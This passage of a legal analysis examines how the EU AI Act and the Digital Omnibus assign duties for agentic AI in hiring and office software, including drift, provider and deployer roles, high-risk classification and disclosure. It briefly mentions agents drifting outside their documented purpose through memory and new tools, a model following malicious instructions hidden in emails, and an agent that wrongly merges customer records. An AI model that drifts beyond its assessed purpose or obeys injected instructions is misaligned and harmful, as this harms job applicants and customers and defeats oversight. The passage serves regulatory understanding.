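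A change in one product can also affect another that nobody has changed. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor recalibrates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, following a plan declared in advance. That update is probably not a substantial modification. But another vendor's ward alarm uses the scores to set its thresholds, and the alarm may now perform worse. An update to D's agent could affect A's rankings in the same way.

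Small updates may also combine to turn a tool that sorts CVs into an agent that runs the whole selection process, even if no single update is substantial. Schnurr suggests periodically checking the combined effect of such updates, but notes that this would add to the cost of compliance. The check seems worth that cost for subscription software, which may change many times a year, because without it the first assessment could describe a product that no longer exists. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

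### Systems that predate the rules

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026, unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus describes the exempt systems as those placed on the market before the relevant provisions apply. For hiring tools, the high-risk provisions now apply from 2 December 2027.

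The recital extends this grace period to a whole "type and model". If A lawfully supplied one unit before the cut-off, it can keep supplying others without new obligations or certification as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after the cut-off, all the high-risk duties apply. According to the European Commission's draft, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

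This arrangement suits machines manufactured in identical copies. With subscription software, it is unclear what counts as a unit or when the design has changed. An employer that subscribes in 2029 could receive a hiring agent that has never had to meet the high-risk requirements, provided its design dates from before the cut-off. The grace period also gives A a reason not to redesign an old agent, even if doing so would make it safer.

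Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But Article 3(23) measures a modification against the initial conformity assessment, and an older system may never have had one. A and the regulator would then need another baseline, such as the technical documentation from the cut-off date. Adding an agent to an old keyword filter would be a significant change against any baseline, but replacing the model inside an existing agent might not be.

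### Drift through memory and new tools

An agent's behaviour can change without any update. For example, A's assistant might keep notes on which of its rejections recruiters reverse. After six months, the notes might lead it to favour applicants from two well-known employers, although A has released no update and B's model has not changed.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in a running agent. Adaptation that the provider foresaw, tested and documented is not a substantial modification. Further training that alters the model's weights may be one if the provider did not cover it in the conformity assessment. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which the agent discovers new ways to use its tools, combines them to do work outside its documented purpose, or gradually changes because of memories it keeps between sessions. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU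 product rules, has a test for software changes, but it assumes a distinct event such as a patch, which drift lacks.

They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. A provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did when assessed cannot show that it meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight, logging and monitoring. This argument is stronger than one based on Article 3(23), because a provider has to meet these requirements throughout the system's life, whether or not drift counts as a modification.

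The conclusion is wrong about the date, however. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the AI Act's high-risk requirements were already binding. These requirements do not apply to hiring agents until 2 December 2027, so until then they do not keep an untraceable hiring agent off the market. The grace period exempts some older systems for longer.

From that date, the conclusion applies to new systems, but only to agents whose drift cannot be traced. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping dated copies of an agent's memory, tool list and policy settings, and monitoring its behaviour against the original assessment. A could then run January's applications again with June's memory and compare the scores. It would need several runs with each memory, because a model's output can vary by chance. An assistant that has a fixed set of tools and erases its notes after each vacancy would be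 easier to check.

For arrangements of several agents, however, Nannini and colleagues report that no validated method yet exists for evaluating drift. They cite work by Rath that measured such drift, but the drift followed irregular paths that current monitoring tools are not built to detect. A also faces a more basic obstacle. It can copy its own assistant's memory but not that of D's agent without D's permission, even if the two agents count as one system.

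## Who is the provider and who is the deployer when an agent arrives inside existing software?

Even when it is clear where an AI system ends, the duties attached to it depend on who its provider and deployer are. Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the system is free. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use.

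Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. Schnurr explains that putting it into service means supplying it for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. A company can therefore be a provider without selling anything.

An agentic feature normally carries the vendor's name, so the provider is easy to identify. The deployer can be harder, because an agent added in an update may start running before any customer has chosen to use it.

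### Who decided to switch it on?

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved in July, explain what "authority" means. They concern Article 50, which requires openness about AI interactions and AI-generated content, but the definition they interpret applies to the whole Act.

On this reading, a company has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it uses the system and its outputs. It does not need technical control. An employer that decides what to use its hiring assistant for is therefore still the deployer, even if it cannot inspect or alter the underlying model.

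An employee who works under a company's instructions and control is not a separate deployer, and the company remains the deployer if freelancers operate the system on its behalf. But a company is not a deployer if it only orders an advert from an agency and does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI. A broadcaster or online platform that only passes on other people's AI-generated content is not a deployer either.

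Suppose vendor A adds its hiring assistant to existing subscriptions overnight and switches it on for every customer. The assistant then rejects applicants on behalf of an employer that subscribed years ago to store CVs. The employer did not decide to deploy an agent, and in that respect it resembles the company that ordered the advert. But the advertising agency chose to use AI and is itself a deployer, whereas A has only supplied the assistant, so there may be no deployer if the employer is not one.

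The guidelines do not discuss default settings. On the most sensible reading, the employer becomes the deployer once someone with the power to switch the assistant off knows about it and leaves it on, or once recruiters start relying on its rankings. An employer that never noticed the update is a harder case, because a company can hardly take responsibility for a decision it doesn't know about. A regulator might reply that the employer accepted updates when it subscribed, and that inattention should not reduce its duties. The answer matters to applicants because, once the high-risk rules apply, the deployer must tell them that such a system is helping to decide their case.

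Keeping an agent off by default avoids most of this uncertainty, because an identifiable person has to turn it on. Workable's customers have to start the agent on a particular job, and a Windows administrator has to enable agents on a device. If an employee turns on an agent with permission, the decision is the company's. The guidelines don't cover a recruiter who starts an agent against company policy. That recruiter could be the deployer, because they are not following the company's instructions and the work is not personal.

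### Five situations

| Situation | Provider of the AI system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An employer subscribes to a hiring assistant and chooses to use it | The HR software vendor | The employer |
| A firm builds an agent on another firm's model and sells it under its own name | The firm that built the agent | The business that buys it |
| A company builds an agent for its own staff | The company | The same company |
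| An employee uses a general assistant to filter job applications | Disputed: the assistant's maker or the employer | The employer, if the employee acts under its instructions |
| A private person lets the system assistant order groceries | The company that supplies the assistant | Nobody |

Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a November 2026 post on a German law blog, gives much the same answers for every situation except the employee's, where it leans towards treating the employer as the provider. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that when a firm builds an agent on someone else's model, the model maker's compliance work does not cover the agent. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff may not realise that it is a provider, since it has no customers.

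Many companies do something between buying an agent and building one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the vendor is the provider when a customer fits a finished product into its existing processes without modifying it or adding components. If the customer retrains a generative system on new data and puts it into service under its own name, the customer is the provider of a new system, and the original maker remains responsible for the original. The guidelines give no example close enough to settle whether an employer that adds one connector to a bought assistant and renames it "Anna from HR" is a provider or a deployer.

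*Mind The Gap* argues that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when an agent combines parts from different sources. In its example, a company takes a language model that anyone can download, runs it in a loop using the LangChain toolkit, and gives it access to a live database. The paper finds no clear framework in the Act for deciding who is liable for what the resulting agent does.

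The duties in this example are fairly clear under the Act, although it doesn't establish who pays compensation. The downloaded model was not an AI system until the company added the loop and the tools. The company has therefore developed a new system and put it into service, which makes it both provider and deployer. The two roles remain distinct, and the company owes the duties of both.

The argument is stronger if the customer starts with a finished agent. Office staff who connect a general assistant to their live customer database may change what it can do as much as the company that used LangChain did. But if the use is not high-risk and the assistant keeps its vendor's name, the vendor is still the provider, even though the assistant had no access to that database when it was sold. The customer has only a deployer's duties, which are few outside the high-risk categories.

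### Private use

The personal-use exception appears both in the definition of a deployer and in Article 2(10), which exempts people who use AI in "a purely personal, non-professional activity" from deployers' obligations. The European Commission counts an activity as professional if it brings the person a regular economic benefit or is otherwise part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. A student who has AI write homework is therefore outside the deployer rules, while a restaurant owner who has a phone's assistant look for a waiter to hire is within them.

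The exception covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional. Someone who uses an agent as an unpaid volunteer for a sports club may meet only the second condition, and Digitalisierung & Recht considers use in a club to fall outside the exception. The same phone assistant can therefore have a deployer when its owner uses it for the club and none when the owner uses it for personal matters, although it works the same way in both cases.

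The exception does not cover providers, so Google still has to meet a provider's obligations when Gemini orders groceries for a private person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. For agents, the European Commission says in its guidelines that the design must also disclose on whose behalf the agent is acting. If the assistant writes to a plumber, the plumber should learn both facts. The Commission acknowledges that a provider cannot always identify in advance when its agent will deal directly with someone other than the user.

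The lack of a deployer matters little with groceries, because a deployer of an ordinary agent mainly has to label certain published content and support its staff's understanding of AI. The Digital Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), clarifies that the duty to support staff does not require any particular level of knowledge. The lack of a deployer matters more if private use enters a field the Act treats as high-risk. Parents who have an assistant rank applicants for a nanny's job are probably acting personally, and if so, nobody has a deployer's duty to tell the applicants that AI is being used.

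### How a customer becomes a provider

A customer that starts as a deployer can become a provider. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on an existing high-risk system, as a payroll company would if it resold A's hiring assistant under its own brand. It can substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk after the change. Or, under Article 25(1)(c), it can change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

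The most likely way for someone other than the original provider to become the provider of an agent inside office software is to change its purpose. This applies when the system is already on the market or in service and is not classified as high-risk, even if it is a general-purpose system. A person or company that gives it a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, such as selecting job applicants, then counts as the provider and must meet the duties in Article 16, including the conformity assessment.

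A customer can become the provider without changing any code. Schnurr gives a clear example in which a company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider because it has given the system a new purpose.

In a less clear example, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. People in HR still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it systematically compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr cannot say whether this is enough to change the system's purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. Even if a recruiter makes the final decision, the use is not harmless, because a summary that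 leaves out a qualification can affect who gets an interview. But it would be strange if one employee's prompt could oblige a company to carry out a conformity assessment.

Read literally, Article 25(1) could also make the parents hiring a nanny providers, because it can apply to any "other third-party" and the exception in Article 2(10) removes only the obligations of deployers. A court would probably avoid requiring a family to produce technical documentation, but it would have to look beyond the wording of the exception.

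### Is the assistant's maker already the high-risk provider?

By contrast, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boiling the Frog* that when an employee uses a general agent to prioritise or filter job applications, the agent's maker is the provider of a high-risk system. In their view, a product marketed as general-purpose is intended for every use that its maker has not consistently and explicitly forbidden in its instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents. Even if the employee started the high-risk use, they argue, that cannot change what the maker intended.

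The Commission's draft classification guidelines support the first half of this argument. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, and that a bare disclaimer is not enough if those materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The second half is too broad, because Article 25(1)(c) exists to address cases where someone other than the first provider changes a system's intended purpose, and it expressly includes general-purpose systems.

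The two rules fit together because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk". If the maker failed to exclude recruitment, its agent was arguably high-risk from the start, so the maker is the provider and the employer is only the deployer. If the maker excluded recruitment clearly and consistently, the agent was not high-risk when sold, and an employer that adopts it for recruitment becomes the provider. Bisconti and colleagues are therefore right about some general agents, depending largely on what their makers have written.

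They also assume that in this situation "someone must be a high-risk AI provider", which the Act doesn't guarantee. Suppose the maker has properly excluded recruitment, the employer has never approved that use, and one employee uses the agent to filter job applications for an afternoon. The maker did not intend this use, and it is doubtful whether the employer changed the agent's purpose. The employee might be a "third-party" under Article 25, but making one employee responsible for a conformity assessment would make no more sense than making the parents responsible.

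### What the first provider owes

When a customer becomes the provider, Article 25(2) releases the original vendor from that role for "that specific AI system". The vendor must then cooperate closely with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
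- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This opt-out is carelessly worded, because it makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the vendor from its role as provider. Read literally, it leaves a vendor that opts out as a provider alongside the customer. The drafters probably meant to remove only the duty to cooperate, since the opt-out goes on to mention that duty and the handover of documentation.

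Schnurr identifies further gaps. The Act does not specify where the vendor must put its restriction or whether technical safeguards must back it up. A customer that changes a system's purpose also appears to have no direct duty to tell the vendor, so a vendor with thousands of customers may not know that it owes any of them help.

A vendor that consistently excludes recruitment can thus keep its agent out of the high-risk class and owe no help to a customer that ignores the exclusion. That customer has all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to a vendor that never wanted its product used for hiring, and the customer can buy a product designed for that purpose. It is less fair if the vendor's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs, though the exclusion may well fail then.

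Gardhouse and colleagues note that under US software policy, vendors have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users. They warn that this can undermine risk management when the person responsible has no practical control. An employer can stop using a general assistant for hiring, but it cannot test the underlying model as thoroughly as the model's maker can.

### Suppliers and tools chosen while the agent runs

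Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may publish voluntary model terms for some of these contracts.

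Vendor A's hiring assistant uses B's model, C's calendar connector and D's background-check agent, so A needs an agreement with each of them. The duty to have an agreement is one of the few in the Act that can apply to the maker of a connector, since a connector is not an AI system. C is exempt if it releases the connector publicly under a free and open-source licence. B could not use that exemption for a general-purpose model.

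The Digital Omnibus added models by name to the list in Article 25. Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The adopted article contains no penalty of its own.

Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2). Schnurr therefore finds it unclear whether a vendor that has forbidden high-risk modification must still help when someone builds its system into a high-risk product. The preamble favours cooperation but doesn't settle the question. Under Recital 85, as reproduced by DATUREX, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems, "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation". In practice, the vendor may be able to refuse to sign an agreement,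 and the company building the product would then have to find another supplier.

Written agreements work poorly for an agent that finds its own tools. If A's assistant picks a checking service abroad from an open directory, A may have no contract with that service. Donnelly reports in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI it need not break* that Jones has called the Act's compliance framework "structurally inadequate" for agents that autonomously use third-party tools in several jurisdictions, a problem Jones calls "agentic tool sovereignty".

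For high-risk agents, this criticism is weaker than it seems. If A needs an agreement with every supplier, it can comply with the Act by limiting the assistant to tools whose suppliers have signed one or are exempt, though this removes some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Standard online terms that the agent accepts automatically would be a doubtful substitute, because they are unlikely to specify the help A needs for its conformity assessment.

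Jones's objection is harder to answer for other agents. Article 25(4) applies only to high-risk systems, so it requires no agreement when a system assistant picks a tool to plan a holiday. It also refers to a third party that "supplies" something, and the maker of a ride app has arguably supplied nothing to Google when the assistant operates the app through its screen. Even a high-risk agent might therefore use other companies' software this way without an agreement under Article 25.

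The Commission has announced guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which could settle several of these points. They had not been published when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. In November, Digitalisierung & Recht based its explanation of Article 25 on the text of the Act, and the only guidelines it mentioned were the draft ones on classification.

### Terms that make the user responsible

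Vendors also use contracts to assign responsibility. Since 4 November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States. Digitalisierung & Recht reports that Grok Bot's terms make the user the "caller of record", with sole responsibility, and require the agent to identify itself as a virtual assistant acting for the customer.

If xAI offered the bot in the EU on the same terms, it would still be the provider. A private user would not be a deployer, so xAI alone would have duties under the Act for that user's calls. A business user would be a deployer, but xAI would still have the duty to design the agent so that it discloses that it is an AI. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The bot's introduction might also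 need to change, because early analyses of the guidelines cited by Digitalisierung & Recht suggest that a general label such as "assistant" does not make it clear enough that the caller is an AI.

Article 25 mentions reallocating a provider's duties by contract only for a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system. It has no similar wording for a company that modifies a system or changes its purpose. A vendor and its customer can still agree between themselves who bears the cost of a mistake.

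Terms of service can still affect the roles indirectly. If they forbid using a general agent for recruitment, they may release its vendor from helping a customer that uses it for hiring anyway. They also help keep the agent out of the high-risk class, but for this the draft guidelines require the vendor's other materials to agree with the terms. Google's support page and sales page already differ on whether Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. A vendor whose pages differed in the same way about hiring could be the provider of a high-risk system despite its terms.

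## Which duties does the EU AI Act attach to an office or personal agent?

An office agent that answers email and updates customer records is an AI system, but under the AI Act that alone brings few duties. Its provider and deployer must obey the Act's prohibitions and support their staff's understanding of AI, and the provider must design the agent so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The heavier duties, which include risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment, apply only to high-risk systems and, for office software, start on 2 December 2027. Whether a general agent counts as high-risk may depend more on its vendor's sales material than on what the agent does.

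### Two routes to high risk

Article 6(1) concerns products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the product.

This route is unlikely to cover a phone's system assistant, even though a phone is radio equipment. Under the amended wording in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that serves only user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component, and a product does not qualify if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks such as radio interference. An agent would still be a safety component if its failure could endanger someone's health, as might be true of one that adjusts a medical device's settings.

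Article 6(2) covers the uses of AI that Annex III lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment heading includes recruitment, promotion and dismissal, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. The essential services heading includes credit scoring of individuals. Providers carry out the conformity assessment for these uses themselves, except for some biometric systems.

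By this route, classification starts from the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission calls this "the only relevant determinant". Adding or removing a human approval step therefore does not move an agent into or out of the high-risk class. A hiring assistant, for example, remains high-risk if its vendor adds a button for a recruiter's approval.

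The invoice agent can write to suppliers and move money out of a bank account, but an agent sold only for paying suppliers is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list that use. A tool that scores CVs is high-risk even if it can do nothing else. The Commission may add uses to Annex III, but Article 7 limits it to the eight existing areas, so it could not add supplier payments or household shopping merely because agents had become more autonomous.

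The Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes describing which technologies an independent assessment body is competent to check. The words do not affect whether an agent is high-risk.

### An agent sold for everything

Intended purpose is easy to identify for a product with one job, but a general agent's vendor may describe no particular use or promise help with everything. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's May 2026 draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and sets no consistent limits on it, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

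A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or advertising promote. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the result as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are intended for high-risk uses, and notes that many providers advertise their systems for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

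Suppose vendor E sells an office agent that works through a company's email, documents and calendars. E promises on its website that the agent will take on any office task, and none of its documents mentions a limit. Sorting job applications is an obvious task for an agent that reads email, so under paragraph 12 the agent is high-risk. If E then forbids using the agent for recruitment in its terms of service but keeps a video in which the agent shortlists applicants, the agent is still high-risk. Finally, without changing the agent's code, E removes the video and excludes every use in Annex III from its terms, manual, technical documentation and advertising. The agent is then no longer high-risk.

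The hiring assistant is high-risk even without paragraph 12, because its vendor sells it to rank applicants and no disclaimer can exclude a product's main function. The draft gives a very similar tool as an example of a high-risk system because its rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override them.

For the system assistant, much depends on how its maker advertises it. Google presents Gemini's screen automation as a way to run particular errands in selected apps, which is a fairly specific purpose. An assistant advertised as able to do anything in any app would raise the same problem as E's agent.

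Some personal uses that sound like recruitment are outside the high-risk class. The Commission's draft excludes tools that job seekers use to tailor their own CVs or rank vacancies, because the employer does not control them. But it includes a platform's AI that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need a task done. A phone maker that promotes its assistant for choosing a plumber may therefore be closer to the high-risk class than it expects. The draft doesn't compare the two cases, though there is a reason to treat them differently, since a platform's ranking affects a plumber's access to many customers and an assistant's choice affects one job.

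### Would vendors just rewrite their documents?

Paragraph 12 could make a large share of general agents high-risk because of how vendors now advertise them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls it a "very significant expansion" that could reach chatbots and agentic systems, and notes that it could affect deployers as well as providers. On a literal reading, a bakery that uses E's agent only to write minutes would be the deployer of a high-risk system, because the classification applies to the system regardless of how the bakery uses it.

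Few vendors are likely to accept that outcome. To keep every use open, E would have to show that its agent was suitable for selecting staff, marking exams, scoring borrowers and much else. Excluding those uses is far cheaper. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers to draft carefully, but warns that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not work. A clear exclusion also frees the vendor from the duty to help a customer who turns the agent into a high-risk system. The Omnibus added fines for breaching that duty.

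Rewriting is therefore more likely, but E would then lose its shortlisting video and probably some sales to HR departments. To get those sales, it would have to offer a hiring product and assess it for hiring, which is the Act's purpose.

The rule protects applicants least when an employee ignores the exclusion. The agent can still sort applications as well as it did before E edited the manual, and the draft doesn't require E to make the agent refuse. A technical block would protect applicants better than another sentence in the terms of service, but an employee could get around it by asking for a "summary of the strongest letters" without mentioning jobs.

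Paragraph 12 is also open to legal doubt because it treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to include it in the intended purpose. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the draft itself acknowledges that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. When legislators wanted foreseeability to decide whether a rule applied, they wrote that into the law, as in the Omnibus's new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies if generating such images is a system's purpose, but also if the system's design or capabilities make them a reasonably foreseeable outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Annex III contains no such foreseeability test.

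The Commission's better argument is that the definition of intended purpose includes sales material. A vendor that promises help with any office task has arguably specified hiring as a use. This argument supports applying the rule to E based on its original website, but it is weaker against a vendor that describes a few ordinary uses and never mentions recruitment.

### The exemptions and profiling

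A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3). Its provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
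- prepare for an assessment that comes later

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its recruitment examples distinguish between tasks a hiring assistant might perform.

| Task on its own | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a personalised acknowledgement of an application | Exempt | No influence on selection |
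| Propose interview times and send reminders | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Organise CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | No material effect on selection |
| Check a professional licence against an official register | Exempt | The result is only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Score answers and rank applicants | High-risk | Determines who gets an interview |
| Combine background records into a risk score | High-risk | Influences selection and involves profiling |

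An assistant that performs all six tasks is high-risk as a whole because, under the draft, linked functions are assessed together. The exemptions therefore help makers of small, separate tools more than makers of agents, whose appeal is that they carry a job from one step to the next.

A summary of a CV is harder to classify than anything in the table. Software that produces competence profiles for shortlisting falls within the high-risk use, but software that displays an unaltered employment history may not. A general agent's summary omits some facts and emphasizes others, and a recruiter may read nothing else. If the agent also labels applications as more or less useful, the task no longer counts as merely procedural under the draft.

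Profiling removes the exemption even if a system meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes the term from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, reliability, interests or behaviour. Predicting who would do well in a job is profiling, though sorting people by age or height may not be. The hiring assistant is therefore not exempt, even if its ranking is presented as preparation for a recruiter's decision. Recruiters can also be profiled, as in the Commission's example of a tool that evaluates their personal characteristics while looking for inconsistent hiring decisions.

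Profiling removes an exemption from high-risk status for systems listed in Annex III, but it does not make other systems high-risk. A phone assistant that learns its owner's tastes and predicts what they will want for dinner is profiling them, but this does not make it high-risk, because grocery shopping is not in Annex III.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database, although the Omnibus reduced the information they have to enter. Authorities can review the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Vendor E has excluded all the listed uses, so it doesn't need an exemption, and this duty to register doesn't apply to its agent. The database would therefore include the maker of a simple CV organiser but not the maker of a general agent that could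 do the same work and much more.

### Objections from both sides

Companies and campaigners made nearly opposite complaints about the draft. Business groups warned that it could classify general-purpose AI as high-risk (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). In September, the software industry group BSA (2026) objected that the draft treats general-purpose systems as high-risk "if any potential downstream high-risk usage is not prevented".

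That overstates paragraph 12, under which a vendor should describe limits consistently but need not prevent every breach of them. BSA has a stronger argument that the draft may go further than the legislation. If the final text kept the rule but dropped the reference to foreseeable uses, the rule would depend more clearly on what the provider had told its customers.

CDT Europe, a digital rights group, wants several exclusions narrowed. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, it argues that the draft reads Annex III too restrictively on matters such as educational assessment, welfare and migration. It also asks when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. That question matters more for office agents than the disputed exclusions, because if vendors respond to paragraph 12 by excluding recruitment,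 responsibility for hiring uses will pass to employers, who need to know when they take it on.

The text is not yet final. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, promised a final version by the end of the year. Regulators will probably start from that version, though it will not bind the courts.

### What every agent owes

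The prohibitions in Article 5 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's summary page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring and recognising emotions at work. A shopping agent that favours a partner's products probably does not cause enough harm to count as manipulation, but one that exploits a user's confusion to drain their savings could.

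Of the Act's bans, the one on emotion recognition might be the easiest for an office agent to breach. An agent that joins video meetings and uses employees' faces or voices to report who seems bored would be illegal unless it had a medical or safety purpose. An agent that judges mood from the wording of emails is probably outside the ban, because emotion recognition under the Act depends on biometric data and the Commission's draft does not count the content of typed text as biometric data.

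Article 4, on AI literacy, originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. It now requires them to take measures to support that understanding, considering people's training and experience and the context in which they will use the system. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the stricter duty was a burden for smaller companies in particular. An employer that adopts an office agent must still take measures, such as showing staff what the agent can change without approval, but need not prove that everyone has understood.

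### Telling people about the agent

Article 50(1) imposes the main AI-specific duty that now applies to ordinary agents. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission says the article covers agents that can interact with the person instructing them, or with others, while carrying out tasks such as managing correspondence, negotiating or making purchases.

The Commission reads Article 50(1) as also requiring such an agent to name the person it acts for. The article's text only requires that people learn they are dealing with AI. The Commission derives the additional duty from the need to make delegated authority and accountability clear, and a court might not accept that extension. The requirement is sensible, since a supplier who receives an order needs to know who will pay, but it could reveal more than a private user wants, for instance when an assistant is only asking a clinic about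 prices.

The invoice agent may write to a supplier's shared mailbox, where a person or another program could read the message. The provider should therefore build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including someone representing a company. Routing the conversation through other agents does not remove the duty. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when asking for authorisation or reporting a result.

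A label at the top of an email or a spoken statement at the start of a call can satisfy the disclosure duty, but a line in the terms and conditions or a hidden watermark cannot. The agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks.

Of the three emails a Workable applicant might receive, only the agent's is likely to need the notice, because the guidelines exclude simple rule-based replies. If a recruiter properly reviewed the agent's draft and sent it personally, that email would not need the notice either. Having a reviewer is not enough by itself, and a vendor cannot avoid disclosure just by making review possible.

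No notice is needed when it is obvious that a person is interacting with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. One of its examples is an internal assistant for properly trained employees who understand that they are using AI. The vendor of an office agent cannot easily know whether its customers' staff fit that description. Relying on the exception is even riskier when the agent arrives in a familiar program through an update. Even if the exception applied, it would cover only those employees and not the customers the agent writes to.

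### Changes without a notice

Article 50(1) applies only to systems that interact directly with people. The guidelines exclude calls between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach anyone, and systems that have no direct contact with people. If an agent only works on records in the background, Article 50(1) therefore does not require notice to the people those records describe.

Suppose E's agent tidies a shop's customer database. It merges the records of two customers with the same name, and one of them loses her warranty history. The employee who gave the instruction should know that an agent did the work, because it should identify itself when it reports back. The customer has no right to that information under Article 50(1). If the agent had instead emailed her about her warranty, it would have had to disclose that it was AI, even if the email did her no harm.

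The distinction makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, since nobody mistakes a database entry for a human correspondent, but it is a poor guide to which actions matter. From December 2027, the employer's separate duty to inform applicants will partly fill the gap for the hiring assistant, but it will not help the shop's customer.

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, with exceptions such as standard editing. This duty doesn't fill the gap either, because it covers the origin of content and not who changed a record.

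### Duties on the model

Under Article 53, the company that supplies an agent's general-purpose model must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the company to test it, take measures against those risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

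These duties can make an agent built into an office program safer, for example if testing shows that the model follows malicious instructions hidden in emails. But they apply to the model before vendor E connects it to anyone's mailbox. The model's provider does not have to test E's particular combination of tools and permissions, and an error that is harmless in a chat can lose money in a payment system. The disclosure duty in Article 50 does not apply directly to models, although the Commission encourages their providers to help.

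The Omnibus also changed who supervises agents. The AI Office, which already supervises general-purpose models, now has exclusive responsibility for most systems built on such a model when the same corporate group provides both. That would normally include Google's Gemini assistant. National authorities still supervise a hiring assistant that runs on another company's model, so two agents with the same capabilities may have different regulators.

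### What applies when

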